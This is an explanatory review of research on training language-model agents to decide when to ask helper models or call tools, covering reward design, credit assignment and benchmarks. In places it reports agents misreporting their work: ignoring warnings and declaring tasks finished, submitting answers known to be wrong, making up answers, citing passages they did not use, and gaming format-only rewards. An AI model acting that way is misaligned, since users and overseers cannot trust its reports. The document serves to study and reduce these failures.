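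Wang and colleagues classified between 35% and 73% of rollouts, across four models, as "Calling Without Looking". This category mixes two problems. In some rollouts no crop contributed anything, while in others the model was already nearly certain before its first call. Many of Qwen3-VL-8B's calls were unnecessary, since it made 64% of them when it was nearly certain, and those crops had almost no effect. In its remaining calls, the content of the crop raised the correct option's lead by 0.55, so the model does use the crops when it is less certain.

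Wang and colleagues suspect that rewards based only on the outcome cause both problems, but they did not train matching models under different rewards to test this.

A penalty for each request should discourage requests whose replies the policy ignores, since they reduce the reward and add nothing. But it can also teach a policy that ignores good advice to stop asking, when it would gain far more by following the advice. Suppose a policy is right 40% of the time alone and would be right 80% of the time if it followed the helper, but it follows only one reply in ten. Asking then raises its success rate to just 44%, which doesn't justify a penalty of 0.1, so training discourages asking. Training also reinforces the few rollouts in which the policy follows the advice, so the result depends on whether it learns to use the replies before it stops asking.

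### Why retrieval and advice are more exposed than code

Ma and colleagues argue that search is easier to fake than code execution. A program's output often becomes the final answer, and a failed program produces a visible error. A policy has to interpret a search result in several steps before it affects the answer, so the policy can ignore the result without leaving an obvious trace. Advice from another model is like a search result in this respect.

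An agent may also run code that doesn't help it answer. In *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, two agents that write and run programs to inspect images. When asked what a glove was made of, one agent wrote a program that only reloaded the original picture. Of the problems each agent solved with tools, 93% for DeepEyesV2 and 96% for Thyme could also be solved without them, either by the same agent with its tools switched off or by a separate text-only model.

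These figures show that the tools were rarely necessary, not that the agents ignored the results. Of the questions where DeepEyesV2 used a tool, it got 9.3% right that its tool-free version got wrong, and 9.4% wrong that the tool-free version got right. Some of these differences are probably due to chance variation between runs. Guo and colleagues also edited finished rollouts and had the agent answer again. On reasoning problems, deleting the program's result but keeping the code preserved DeepEyesV2's pattern of right and wrong answers 82.9% of the time, while keeping the result but deleting the code preserved it only 77.7% of the time. Thyme showed a slight difference in the other direction. So the argument about code holds when the program computes the answer, but not for every program an agent runs.

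### How Proof-of-Use works

Ma and colleagues designed Proof-of-Use to make the policy show how it uses each reply. They first fine-tuned the policy, a 7-billion-parameter model, on example rollouts from GPT-5, then trained it with GRPO. Each reply is a search result, formatted as a list of numbered items. Before the policy continues reasoning, it must label the reply as helpful or unhelpful and, if helpful, cite the numbers of the items it relies on.

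The **citation reward** for a step is +1 if the statement has the right format, the cited numbers exist, and a "yes" verdict cites at least one number or a "no" verdict cites none. Otherwise it is −1. The rollout's score is the average over these steps, or 0 if the policy made no calls.

This check covers only form, so a policy could earn +1 by always declaring the reply helpful and citing any item. The **evidence test** is meant to catch this. For one correctly cited step per rollout, the trainer changes the evidence and measures the probability of a "yes" verdict before (*q*) and after (*q′*) the change. If the policy said "yes", the trainer replaces the cited items with unrelated text and the reward is *q* − *q′*, so a fall from 0.9 to 0.2 gives a reward of 0.7. If the policy said "no", the trainer replaces one item with text that a language model wrote to look relevant, and the reward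 is *q′* − *q*.

The **answer-support reward** comes from a judge, GPT-4o-mini, which scores from 0 to 1 how well the cited evidence supports the final answer. A separate score measures whether the answer is correct. The two combine as

R_a = α × support + (1 − α) × correctness,

α = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ(τ − c̄))).

c̄ is a running average of the policy's correctness, τ is a threshold and κ sets how sharply the weight α shifts. With illustrative values of τ = 0.5 and κ = 10, α is 0.88 when the policy is right 30% of the time and 0.12 when it is right 70% of the time. The reward therefore gives more weight to support early in training, when correct answers are rare, and more to correctness later.

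The final reward is the average of the citation reward, the evidence test and R_a, or −1 if the overall format is wrong. It has no penalty for calls. A correct answer without a call earns at most one-third, because only correctness can contribute. A wrong answer with perfect citations and a score of 0.7 on the evidence test earns at least 0.57. This reward is reasonable for a research agent that should provide a source for everything, but it would teach a policy to ask for help with questions it can already answer.

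### Results

The table gives the percentage of answers that a language-model judge accepted. Proof-of-Use trained on questions from HotpotQA and 2Wiki, while the original DeepResearcher's training data included Natural Questions and TriviaQA.

| Question set | Proof-of-Use | DeepResearcher | DeepResearcher with extra tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 67.2 | 64.3 | 61.7 |
| 2Wiki | 78.0 | 66.6 | 67.4 |
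| Natural Questions | 67.2 | 61.9 | 58.7 |
| TriviaQA | 89.6 | 85.0 | 82.1 |
| MuSiQue | 34.1 | 29.3 | 26.5 |
| Bamboogle | 74.6 | 72.8 | 70.4 |
| PopQA | 61.2 | 52.7 | 54.5 |

Proof-of-Use leads on all seven sets, including the five it did not train on. Its lead on Bamboogle is about two of 125 questions. When answers are scored by word overlap (F1), it narrowly trails another system on HotpotQA, TriviaQA and Bamboogle. Proof-of-Use was trained using a language model's judgments of correctness, which may have helped it in tests that a language model scored.

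Ma and colleagues also tested the agents on biomedical questions with a search tool they had not seen in training, then added a tool that was useless for the task. On the BioASQ questions, the useless tool lowered DeepResearcher's score from 38.9 to 31.8 and Proof-of-Use's from 45.6 to 43.9. On PQArefEval, DeepResearcher fell from 42.1 to 37.6, while Proof-of-Use barely changed (48.7 to 48.3).

In the ablations, testing the evidence at two steps per rollout instead of one made training steadier and raised the final score. Using a fixed average of support and correctness slowed learning and lowered the final score. Without the answer-support reward, training was unstable and often collapsed.

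The GPT-5 examples alone don't explain the gains, since the model scored only 45.5 on HotpotQA before reinforcement learning. But none of the ablations trains that same starting model by rewarding only format and correctness, so it's uncertain how much the new rewards contribute as a whole. The scores also measure accuracy, which an agent could improve by searching better without depending more on what it reads.

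### What a changed verdict proves

Suppose the policy asks where James Cameron comes from, and the trainer replaces the reply "Canada" with text about football. The policy's verdict changes from "yes" to "no", which earns a high reward on the evidence test. But the policy may still answer "Canada" from memory. The test shows that the policy read the reply, but not that its answer depended on the reply.

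A model can also reject an answer when asked to judge it, then adopt it when solving the problem. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, had twelve models judge a proposed answer in one trial and solve the problem with that proposal in view in another. On logic problems, models adopted 93% to 100% of the proposals they had correctly rejected. In a Llama model, the researchers could detect the verdict in the model's internal activity, but altering that activity hardly affected the answer. In a Gemma model, the same kind of change did affect the answer. Proof-of-Use training might strengthen the link between verdict and answer, but its evidence test doesn't measure that link.

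*TACO* (2026), a training method for tool use, tests more directly whether a call helped. It scores the answer the policy would give just before a tool call and the one it would give after the reply. The difference between the scores measures the whole effect of the call, including any extra reasoning that follows. Replacing the reply with unrelated text shows how much of that effect comes from the reply's content.

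Replacing the real reply with an unrelated one is most informative on questions that the policy rarely solves alone. Suppose its success rate is 10% without help and 80% with the real reply. If an unrelated reply gives 12%, the improvement came from the content of the real reply. If it gives 78%, the policy probably benefited from something else, such as having to write down what it didn't know. The test is less informative on questions that the policy always solves alone, because its answer should stay the same whatever the reply says.

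### Citations can be decorative too

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) tested whether citations point to the passages a model actually used. They gave a model five passages and had it cite one for each sentence of its answer. They then copied four words from a sentence into a passage the model had not cited for it, and ran the model again. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon.

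On three question sets based on Wikipedia, the citation moved to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of sentences. On a set based on web pages, it moved for 3%. Three search agents trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers, including Search-R1, did no better, and one did 3 points worse on the web-page set. The study could reliably detect only differences of about 7 points or more, and it gave the agents fixed passages instead of letting them search.

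A control is essential in this kind of test. In one version, Khan and Bhuyan added words to a passage that the answer already cited for another sentence. The model cited that passage somewhere in 100% of cases without the added words and in 79% to 90% with them. Without the control, the 79% to 90% could be mistaken for an effect of the added words.

The results show that a model can choose a citation by matching words, but they don't prove that one citation in seven is false. Once the researchers have added the words, the altered passage contains part of the claim, so citing it could be a literal reading of the instructions. A judge that checks whether the cited text supports the answer would miss citations chosen by word matching, because a policy can decide on an answer first and look for support afterward. Khan and Bhuyan propose running their test during training and penalizing citations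 that follow the planted words, but they have not tried it.

### When ignoring a reply is right

A policy is right to reject a bad reply after reading it, but its final answer then looks the same as if it had never read the reply. *ToolGate* (2026) examined 309 cases in which an image agent had the right answer before a tool returned a wrong result. The agent switched to a wrong answer in 43 of them (13.9%) and correctly kept its own answer in the rest.

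Misleading advice can do harm even when the policy already has all the information it needs. In *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026), three models navigated to targets with or without directions. Good directions helped all three when they could see only their surroundings. When the models had a full map, misleading directions made two of them reach fewer targets. The harm seemed to arise when the wrong route differed from the right one at the first step. When the two routes began the same way, the wrong directions could even help.

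Kawada and Kellis describe how a proposed answer changes a model's beliefs with the formula

p(y | e) ∝ q(y)^w × exp φ(y),

where q(y) is the probability the model gave to answer *y* before seeing the proposal *e*, and φ(y) is the boost for the proposed answer. The weight *w* is 1 for an ideal reasoner. In their arithmetic tests it was between 0.20 and 0.65, so the models gave too little weight to what they already believed.

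Suppose a model favors the right answer over a wrong one by 9 to 1, and a helper's proposal multiplies the odds of the wrong one by four. With *w* at 1, the model still favors the right answer by 2.25 to 1. With *w* at 0.4, the odds fall to 0.6 to 1 and the model adopts the helper's mistake.

The same helper can therefore improve a weak policy and harm a strong one. If a helper is right 70% of the time, a policy that always follows it gains 30 percentage points of accuracy if it would have been right 40% of the time alone, and loses 20 if it would have been right 90% of the time. Kawada and Kellis also found that models more readily accept errors they were already inclined to make. A policy may be especially likely to accept wrong answers from a helper that shares its typical mistakes, perhaps because both come from the same model family.

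A model can also react to evidence about a helper and still make the wrong choice. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, gave seven models 324 scenarios with known costs and probabilities, so they could calculate the best choice at each of three steps. GPT-5.6 Sol made all three choices correctly in 97% of scenarios, while the other models did so in 57% to 82%. Claude Sonnet 5 changed its behavior whenever the evidence called for it, but often chose more protection than the situation justified.

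In 32 scenarios where checking a partner's work wasn't worth its cost, Claude Sonnet 5 paid for a check in 29 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. Across all models, 61 of 108 needless checks would have been useless even if they had been free, because no result could have led to a better decision. Similarly, a request to a helper can't improve a decision if the policy would act the same way after any reply.

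### Do models follow advice?

The failure analysis by Sowietzki and colleagues suggests that ignored advice limits what good timing can achieve. They used a language model to assign a main cause to each failed attempt. On software tasks, ignored input from another agent was the main cause of 58% of ARIA's failures. The share was 16% when advice came at random moments, 47% with the hand-written rule, and 71% with advice at every opportunity, up to ten times per task.

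Part of this increase occurs because fixing other problems makes ignored advice a larger share of the remaining failures. But the number of such failures also rose, from about 17 in 150 attempts with random timing to about 45 with ARIA. The executor ignored advice most often just before submitting its work (36% to 40% of the time), which is also when ARIA most often consulted the advisor. In customer-service tasks, the rate stayed below 7% throughout.

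A manual check of 40 failures matched the automatic label in 35, but in only 7 of 10 for ARIA. In every checked case where the last consultation had warned that the work was off track, the executor received the advice but declared the task finished without correcting anything. The analysis covers only failed attempts, so it leaves out cases where an executor ignored bad advice and succeeded. These figures therefore can't show how often ignoring advice was a mistake.

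*Collective Reasoning, Single-Writer Execution* (2026) describes another system in which specialist models review an executor's plan. In 12 rounds the reviewers proposed a different next step. The executor adopted part of their advice in two of these and kept its own plan in the other ten. *Feedback Friction* (2025) found similar resistance to good feedback and ruled out the model's confidence, its familiarity with the data and the complexity of the reasoning as explanations. Sampling answers differently helped only modestly.

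In other experiments, models made much better use of help. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared how well models revised flawed responses with and without feedback that pointed out a problem. On real conversations, feedback raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. The small model gained more, whereas Lee and colleagues found that small models gained less from hints. Feedback on a finished response may be easier to use than a hint in the middle of a difficult problem.

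The wording of advice also affects how much it helps. In *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter executor gained more from exact instructions than from advice to reason carefully. A large executor benefited mainly from general directions, such as covering every entity named in the question. A small model may therefore do better to ask a specific question with a usable answer than to ask for general guidance.

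### Proof-of-Use with a model as the helper

Parts of Proof-of-Use would need to change if the helper were another model. A search returns several items, so the policy has to choose what to cite, but a helper usually returns a single message, which the policy could cite every time, even when it ignored the answer. The trainer could instead number the claims in the message and have the policy accept or reject each one.

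The evidence test could make a policy too trusting. After a "no" verdict, it rewards the policy for becoming more confident in text that looks relevant but may be false. The answer-support reward has a similar weakness, because the helper's message fully supports an answer that repeats the helper's mistake. This reward also has the most weight early in training, when the policy may still be too weak to recognize bad advice.

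A better test for advice would include some replies that are correct, some that are unrelated, and some that are plausible but wrong. The policy should use the correct replies, ignore the unrelated ones, and reject the wrong ones when it can check them. When it can't check, following a usually reliable helper is still the best choice, even though the helper will sometimes be wrong. If the policy is right 20% of the time alone and the helper is right 80% of the time, penalizing the policy every time it adopts a wrong reply would discourage it from taking advice that quadruples its success rate.

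## How can each request be rewarded on its own merits?

An outcome reward gives a single score to a rollout that may contain many requests, so the score doesn't show which requests helped. Determining which ones did is the problem of *credit assignment*. Suppose the policy makes three requests on the *Titanic* question. The first is who directed the film, which the policy could have answered without help. The second is where James Cameron comes from, which it couldn't have answered. The third is whether Cameron is Canadian, which the helper's previous reply already stated. The policy then answers "Canada" and receives a reward of 1.

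The table leaves out the penalty for requests and assumes that the average attempt at this question earns 0.30. The second column gives the policy's chance of a correct answer if it made no further requests.

| Step | Chance afterward | Credit from the result | Credit from the change in chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.30 | | |
| Asks who directed the film | 0.30 | +0.70 | 0 |
| Asks where Cameron comes from | 0.95 | +0.70 | +0.65 |
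| Asks whether Cameron is Canadian | 0.95 | +0.70 | 0 |
| Answers "Canada" | 1 | +0.70 | +0.05 |

Crediting requests for the final result reinforces all three equally, while crediting each request for how much it changes the chance of success gives almost all the credit to the useful one. With a penalty of 0.1 per request, the two needless requests would get −0.1 each and the useful one +0.55, which matches the rule that asking is worthwhile when q − p > c.

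The difference matters even more when a good request comes before a wrong answer. If the policy had misread the reply and answered "Britain", credit based on the result would be −0.30 at every step, so training would discourage the useful request too. Credit based on the change in the chance of a correct answer would still give the request +0.65 and the answer −0.95. Deng and colleagues' search agents collapsed because GRPO kept discouraging good searches in attempts that later went wrong.

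*Eta Given Delta* (2026) calls the quantity in the last column *marginal tool utility*. It is the chance of solving the task given the calls up to and including this one, minus the chance given only the earlier calls. *ToolGate* points out that a single rollout can't provide the exact value of a call, because it shows what happened after the call but not what would have happened without it. Researchers have tried several substitutes, which differ in how much the trainer has to know in advance and how much computing they take.

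### When the helper judges the request

The helper is well placed to detect a bad request. In Zeng and colleagues' system, the policy loses a point when the helper asks for more context. The helper is instructed to answer by default and to ask for context only if an answer without it would be fundamentally wrong or misleading, so the penalty is meant for requests that even a knowledgeable helper couldn't answer as written.

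Zeng and colleagues compared their policy with Router-R1, which they trained with the same reward on the same small model, Qwen3-4B. Their policy had an average exact-match score of 38.34 over six question sets, compared with 35.53 for Router-R1, a gain of 2.8 points. The gain was largest on PopQA, at 5.6 points, and smallest on 2Wiki, at 0.8.

The penalty may not account for all of this gain. In the Router-R1 version, the helper only provides information and never asks for context, so the policy never incurred the penalty but also never got a second chance to explain what it meant. Separating the two effects would require training a third version in which the helper asks for context but the policy is not penalized for it.

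The feedback requires no extra computation because the helper has to reply anyway. But the helper sees only the request, so it can judge whether the request is clear but not whether the policy needed to make it. For example, "Who directed *Titanic*?" is clear, so this rule doesn't penalize the policy for asking it. The separate penalty for interaction has to discourage unnecessary requests like this one.

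### Checking requests against a list of known gaps

A trainer who knows exactly what information a task is missing can check whether each request asks for it. Scale AI published a benchmark built on this idea in April 2026, with a simulated person as the helper. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, took 300 tasks that leading models could mostly solve, half of them software repairs and half database queries to write in SQL. Annotators then removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each task. These gaps are called *blockers*, and there are three kinds:

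- **Missing information** (42%). A task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining quick.
- **Ambiguous requests** (36%). A task asks about "countries in the Middle East", a list that varies from one user to another.
- **Contradictions** (22%). A task asks about schools in northern California but names schools in southern California.

The model can send questions to the simulated person at any time. Llama-3.3-70B compares each question with the task's list of blockers. If the question targets one of them, the model receives the missing information. Otherwise it receives the words "irrelevant question". Compared with human labels on a sample of questions, Llama's decisions had a precision of 97% and a recall of 91%.

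Most blockers become visible only after work has begun. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the blockers in the SQL tasks when it could inspect the database, but 11% when it had only the task description.

The benchmark's main measure is *Ask-F1*. Precision is the share of the model's questions that target a blocker, and recall is the share of blockers that the model resolves by asking. The score combines them as

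Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A model can't earn a high Ask-F1 score by asking about everything. If it asks 50 questions to resolve four of five blockers, its recall is 80% but its precision is only 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

Trinh and colleagues first tested four leading models from early 2026. They counted a task as solved if at least one of three runs succeeded. The models solved 75% to 89% of tasks when given all the information, but 4% to 24% when they had to decide whether to ask. The table gives the results on the SQL tasks.

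| Model | Solved with all information | Solved when it must ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |

On the software tasks, no model solved more than 9.4% when it had to ask.

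The fall is steeper than the shortfall in asking because the benchmark requires a model to resolve every blocker to solve a task. A model that finds each of four blockers 60% of the time would find all four only 13% of the time. Still, the GPT models' low recall clearly reflects a failure to ask. GPT-5.3-Codex averaged one question per SQL task, although each task had about four blockers.

Trinh and colleagues identified 20 SQL failures in which Claude Opus 4.6 could have asked questions but instead pursued the wrong goal or made something up. In eight of them, it submitted an answer despite clear evidence that the answer was wrong. A policy can therefore recognize a problem and still not ask about it, and a reward for asking addresses this failure directly.

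Newer models do much better. In early December 2026, the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* listed Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.7%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 77.3% and GPT 6 Astra at 65.3%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the paper's, because Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38.3% on the leaderboard and 24% in the paper. But the best score on the leaderboard is about twice that of Opus 4.6, so the best models no longer show the large gap seen in April.

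The list of blockers can also be used to reward each question during training. Trinh and colleagues give +0.3 for a question that targets a blocker and −0.1 for one that is irrelevant or repeats a resolved blocker. At the end of the task, they add the share of blockers the policy found. Suppose a task has four blockers and the policy asks five questions, three of which each resolve a different blocker. It earns 3 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.1 + 0.75 = 1.45. An outcome reward would give it 0, because the unresolved fourth blocker would almost certainly make the solution wrong.

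Solving the task adds nothing to this reward. The idea is that the policy mainly needs to learn to find the blockers, since it can't solve the task otherwise.

In *HiL-Bench*, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B separately on 120 SQL tasks and 120 software tasks, then tested it on 30 other tasks from each domain. According to Scale AI's summary of the work, Ask-F1 rose by 28 percentage points on SQL tasks and 17 on software tasks. The share of tasks solved also rose. Training on SQL tasks improved the model's questions on software tasks, and vice versa, though by less than training on the same kind of task.

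Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general ability to detect uncertainty that it can't resolve alone. The transfer between domains supports this, but both domains use the same simulated person, who answers only narrow questions about one gap at a time. The model may partly have learned how to phrase questions for that simulated person. It also never trained on a task without blockers, so it had no chance to learn that some tasks require no questions.

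This method is hard to apply when the helper is a stronger model. A blocker is a fact that appears nowhere in the task, so every policy needs to ask about it. But the help a small model needs from a large one depends on what the small model already knows and can work out. A list of those needs would differ for each policy and go out of date as the policy learned.

### Asking a judge which steps need help

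Another model can replace the list by judging each decision. *EdgeWise* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for software and command-line tasks with up to 80 steps. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, does most of the work and can hand individual steps to a large model in the cloud.

They first looked for the steps that benefit most from the large model. In about 2,400 attempts, they handed steps to it at random and sorted the steps into six types, such as editing files, searching and testing. Success correlated most strongly with how many of the editing steps the large model handled (0.20, with a 95% interval from 0.10 to 0.30). The correlation was weaker for reading and searching, and close to zero for the other types. From these results, they wrote criteria that mark editing and complex searching as key steps.

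During training, each attempt earns the outcome reward

R = Y + Y / (1 + 0.1C),

where *Y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and *C* is the number of steps handed over. A success earns 2 with no such steps, 1.67 with five and 1.5 with ten. This controls how often the policy hands over steps but not which ones it chooses.

The credit for each choice comes from GPT-5.4-mini, which reads the whole attempt and applies the criteria. If both the policy and this judge would hand over a step, the decision gets +1. If they disagree, it gets −1, whether the policy handed over a step needlessly or kept one that it should have handed over. Shi and colleagues add this credit only to the few tokens that express the decision, giving them an advantage of

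A = A_rollout + β × (N_rollout / N_decision) × d,

where A_rollout is the ordinary GRPO advantage, d is the judge's +1 or −1, and β sets its weight. N_rollout and N_decision are the numbers of training tokens in the whole attempt and in the decisions. If an attempt has 10,000 training tokens and 100 of them express decisions, the judge's credit is multiplied by 100. Without this scaling, the rest of the text would drown it out.

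The table compares versions of the system on Terminal-Bench 2.1, with GPT-5.5 as the large model.

| System | Tasks solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 for every step | 74.2% | $90.31 |
| Random steps to GPT-5.5 | 66.3% | $74.34 |
| Judge decides before each step, no training | 71.9% | $59.16 |
| Trained policy, outcome reward only | 65.2% | $55.05 |
| Trained policy, with credit for each decision | 71.9% | $56.96 |

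With credit for each decision, the policy handed over 5.8 steps per task instead of 9.0, and editing steps rose from 29% to 43% of the steps handed over. The credit clearly changed what the policy handed over, but the evidence that it raised the success rate is weaker. The policy solved 64 of 89 tasks with the credit and 58 without it, and a difference of six tasks could be chance. The cost also rose slightly even though the policy handed over fewer steps, perhaps because those steps were harder and the large model wrote more on each one.

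The trained policy solved the same share of tasks as the judge did when it made the decisions itself, as one would expect from a reward for agreeing with the judge. Training in effect moves the judge's rules into the small model, which can then work without a judge. On SWE-ReBench, another set of software repairs, the trained policy did better than the judge, at 58.2% against 55.5%, and cost 23% less.

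The judge rewards requests of a kind that usually helps, without measuring whether a particular request helped. It may count an easy one-line edit as a key step and not count a test result that the small model can't interpret. The criteria also reflect an average over Qwen3.5-9B's attempts, so a different small model might need different criteria.

A judge can also apply the wrong standard. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), GPT-5 Nano labels a tool call necessary if a competent model couldn't answer the question without the tool, and each unnecessary call incurs a penalty. This standard works for obviously pointless calls, such as a web search on a math problem, but it would work badly for a small model that asks a large one for help, because the small model might need help that a competent model wouldn't.

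### Testing what the policy already knows

*HiPRAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a search agent needed each of its searches. The agent has to write its reasoning in separate steps, each of which either includes a search or relies on memory. For each search, the trainer gives the agent the query as a question on its own, without any search results. Another model then compares the agent's answer with the conclusion it reached after searching. If the two agree, the search counts as redundant.

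In the *Titanic* example, the policy would answer "James Cameron" to the first query from memory, so that search would count as redundant. If it wrongly answered "Britain" to the second, that search would count as needed. The test also works for requests to a model if they make sense on their own. But it uses only one attempt, so a lucky guess can make a useful search look redundant.

Wu and colleagues also look for missing searches. If the agent relied on memory for a step and a checking model finds an error in that step, they count it as a missing search. They don't penalize steps that are correct but incomplete, because that would push the agent to search too often.

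With the small reward for correct formatting included, a correct and well-formatted attempt earns

R = 1 + λ × (good steps / all steps),

where good steps are neither redundant searches nor missing ones. With an illustrative λ of 0.4, an attempt with three good steps out of four earns 1.3. A wrong answer gets no bonus, so the agent can't earn it by searching sensibly and then failing.

Redundant searches fell to 2.3% of all searches, compared with more than 27% in earlier systems. This figure comes from the same kind of test that the reward uses, so it is mainly evidence that the policy learned to satisfy that test. The error rate on steps without a search fell to 29% in the best case. A 7-billion-parameter model reached an average accuracy of 67.2% over seven question sets.

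The labels apply to single steps, but the bonus goes to the whole attempt. With GRPO, a redundant search in a mostly good attempt therefore gets the same advantage as the needed searches around it, and the policy has to learn the difference from comparisons between attempts with more and fewer good steps. The labels make the total score more informative but don't fully solve the credit problem. A trainer could go further by applying each label to the tokens of its own step, as EdgeWise does.

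*AdaVDR* (2026) trains an agent to answer questions about videos. It counts a tool call as necessary if the call finds useful information that the model can't recover without it. Giving necessary calls more weight in training raised their share from 54.6% to 76.2% on one test and from 53.2% to 74.5% on another.

### Comparing outcomes with and without the request

The most direct method is to compare what happens when the policy asks for help with what happens when it carries on alone. *Sibyl* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this in two simulated settings. In ALFWorld, an agent carries out household tasks through text commands. In WebShop, it searches an online store for a product that fits a description. When the policy asks for help, the large model Qwen3.7-Max chooses the next action, and then the policy continues.

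The small model first learns to do the tasks alone. Fang and colleagues then collect examples of useful requests from its failures. At each step of a failed attempt, they check what the large model would have done. If it would have acted differently, they substitute its action and let the small model finish. The step becomes an example if this single change turns the failure into a success.

This test can also wrongly pick out steps where help made no difference. If the policy already succeeds 30% of the time from a given point, a second try will succeed 30% of the time even when the new action is no better. Lee and colleagues reduced this risk for FlyBy by running several continuations with and without help.

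During reinforcement learning, the policy makes eight attempts at each task. Fang and colleagues find points in different attempts where the policy saw the same text and had the same actions available. A request made at such a point gets the credit

(average reward after asking) − (average reward after acting alone).

Suppose all eight attempts pass through the same point. Three ask for help and all succeed, while five carry on alone and one succeeds. The credit for asking is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. This is an estimate of q − p, the quantity that should decide whether to ask. Fang and colleagues multiply this credit by 0.25 and add it to the ordinary advantage. They found that leaving it out or giving it a weight of 1 led to a worse balance between success and requests.

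The results are strong, especially for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. Zeng and colleagues couldn't teach a model of that size to ask for help without supervised examples.

| System | ALFWorld success | Steps handed over | WebShop success | Steps handed over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max alone | 82.4% | 100% | 46.4% | 100% |
| Sibyl, 0.6B policy | 95.2% | 7.7% | 80.4% | 64.8% |
| Sibyl, 1.7B policy | 97.4% | 2.8% | 84.6% | 3.1% |

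The small policies beat their helper because they had trained on these tasks and the helper hadn't. Much of their success doesn't depend on asking for help. After the first stage, the 0.6-billion-parameter policy already solved 90.0% of ALFWorld tasks and 60.8% of WebShop tasks by itself.

The final policy also did much better than one that asked at random at nearly the same rate. But the policy that asked at random seems to have been the one from the first stage, which had less training, so this comparison doesn't isolate the value of good timing.

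The credit includes no penalty for asking, so a request that makes no difference gets a credit of zero and is not directly discouraged. Fang and colleagues instead reduce requests by training the policy to learn from the helper's advice, so that it can handle similar situations alone. This may explain why the smaller policy still handed over almost two-thirds of its steps in WebShop. Subtracting a fixed penalty from each request's credit would turn it into the full rule for asking.

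The method also depends on different attempts reaching the same point. That happens often in ALFWorld, where rooms and commands are limited, but two attempts at a math problem rarely contain identical text after the first few words. If no attempt acted from the same point without asking for help, a request's credit is zero. Even in ALFWorld, two attempts can appear to be at the same point when one has completed more of the task.

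If the environment can be saved and restored, the trainer can run the missing comparison. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) does this for software tasks. It returns to a chosen step, takes a different action, lets the policy finish, and credits the original action with the difference between the two results. To score a request for help this way, the trainer would compare it with having the policy carry on alone.

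A single comparison is very noisy. Suppose asking succeeds 80% of the time and carrying on without asking succeeds 60% of the time. If we compare one attempt of each kind, the difference is +1 in 32% of cases, 0 in 56% and −1 in 12%. The average is the correct 0.20, but measuring it to within about 0.10 takes roughly 40 pairs. Training can tolerate this noise because it averages over many updates, but a single pair isn't enough to tell whether one particular request was worthwhile.

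*Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) applies the same idea to the helper. It trains a model to criticize an agent's work and explores rewarding each criticism by how much better the agent does with it than without it. To reduce noise, it gives both runs the same random numbers. But adding the criticism makes one run's text longer, so the two runs soon stop corresponding step by step. The comparison used only 20 validation tasks and didn't settle whether this reward is better.

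In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), one model thinks about a problem and another solves it. The thinker's credit is their joint reward minus the reward when the solver works alone. This is easy to calculate when there is only one contribution to remove. In *General learned delegation by clones* (2026), a model delegates work to copies of itself, and removing each copy's contribution in turn would take a lot of computation. The method instead ignores copies that evidently contributed nothing, which takes less computation but introduces a bias.

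### Predicting the change instead of measuring it

A trained predictor can estimate the chance of success before and after each request without running the task again. Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask*, add a small network to the policy for this purpose. It learns from the policy's own attempts to predict whether the final answer will be correct. Their method, CARL, divides each attempt into segments. One segment ends when the policy sends a search or runs some code, another when it has summarized the result, and the last when it answers. If V is the predicted chance of success, each segment before the last gets the credit

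V(after the segment) − V(before it),

and the last gets the actual reward minus the prediction just before it. This is the calculation in the opening table, with one difference. The predictor assumes that the policy will go on behaving as it usually does, which may include asking for help.

Suppose the policy succeeds 30% of the time alone and 95% of the time with help, and asks in 90% of its attempts. Its overall chance of success before deciding is 0.885. Asking then gets a credit of +0.065, and carrying on alone gets −0.585 on average. The credit for a useful request is small because the predictor's estimate already includes the high chance of asking. The difference in credit between the two choices is still 0.65, so training favors asking as strongly as it should.

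The separate segments also distinguish a bad search from a bad reading of the results. If a search finds the right page but the policy summarizes it incorrectly, the search gets positive credit and the summary gets negative credit.

Kumar and colleagues compared CARL with Search-R1 on three sets of questions that require searching. CARL's exact-match score was 6.7 points higher with a 7-billion-parameter model and 9.6 points higher with a 3-billion-parameter model. On questions the larger model could answer from memory, CARL used tools 53% less than Search-R1 trained with PPO and was 9.8 points more accurate.

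CARL doesn't penalize searching. A needless search barely changes the chance of success, so it gets almost no credit, whereas an outcome reward reinforces it whenever the answer is right. CARL therefore doesn't encourage needless searches, but it doesn't account for differences in price. If the helper charges for each request, the trainer would still have to subtract the cost from the reward.

Before the main training, Kumar and colleagues had the policy attempt easy and hard questions with and without tools, and trained the predictor on the results. Without this preparation, exact match on HotpotQA was about 9 points lower. Search-R1's PPO version received the same preparation, so the preparation alone doesn't explain CARL's advantage.

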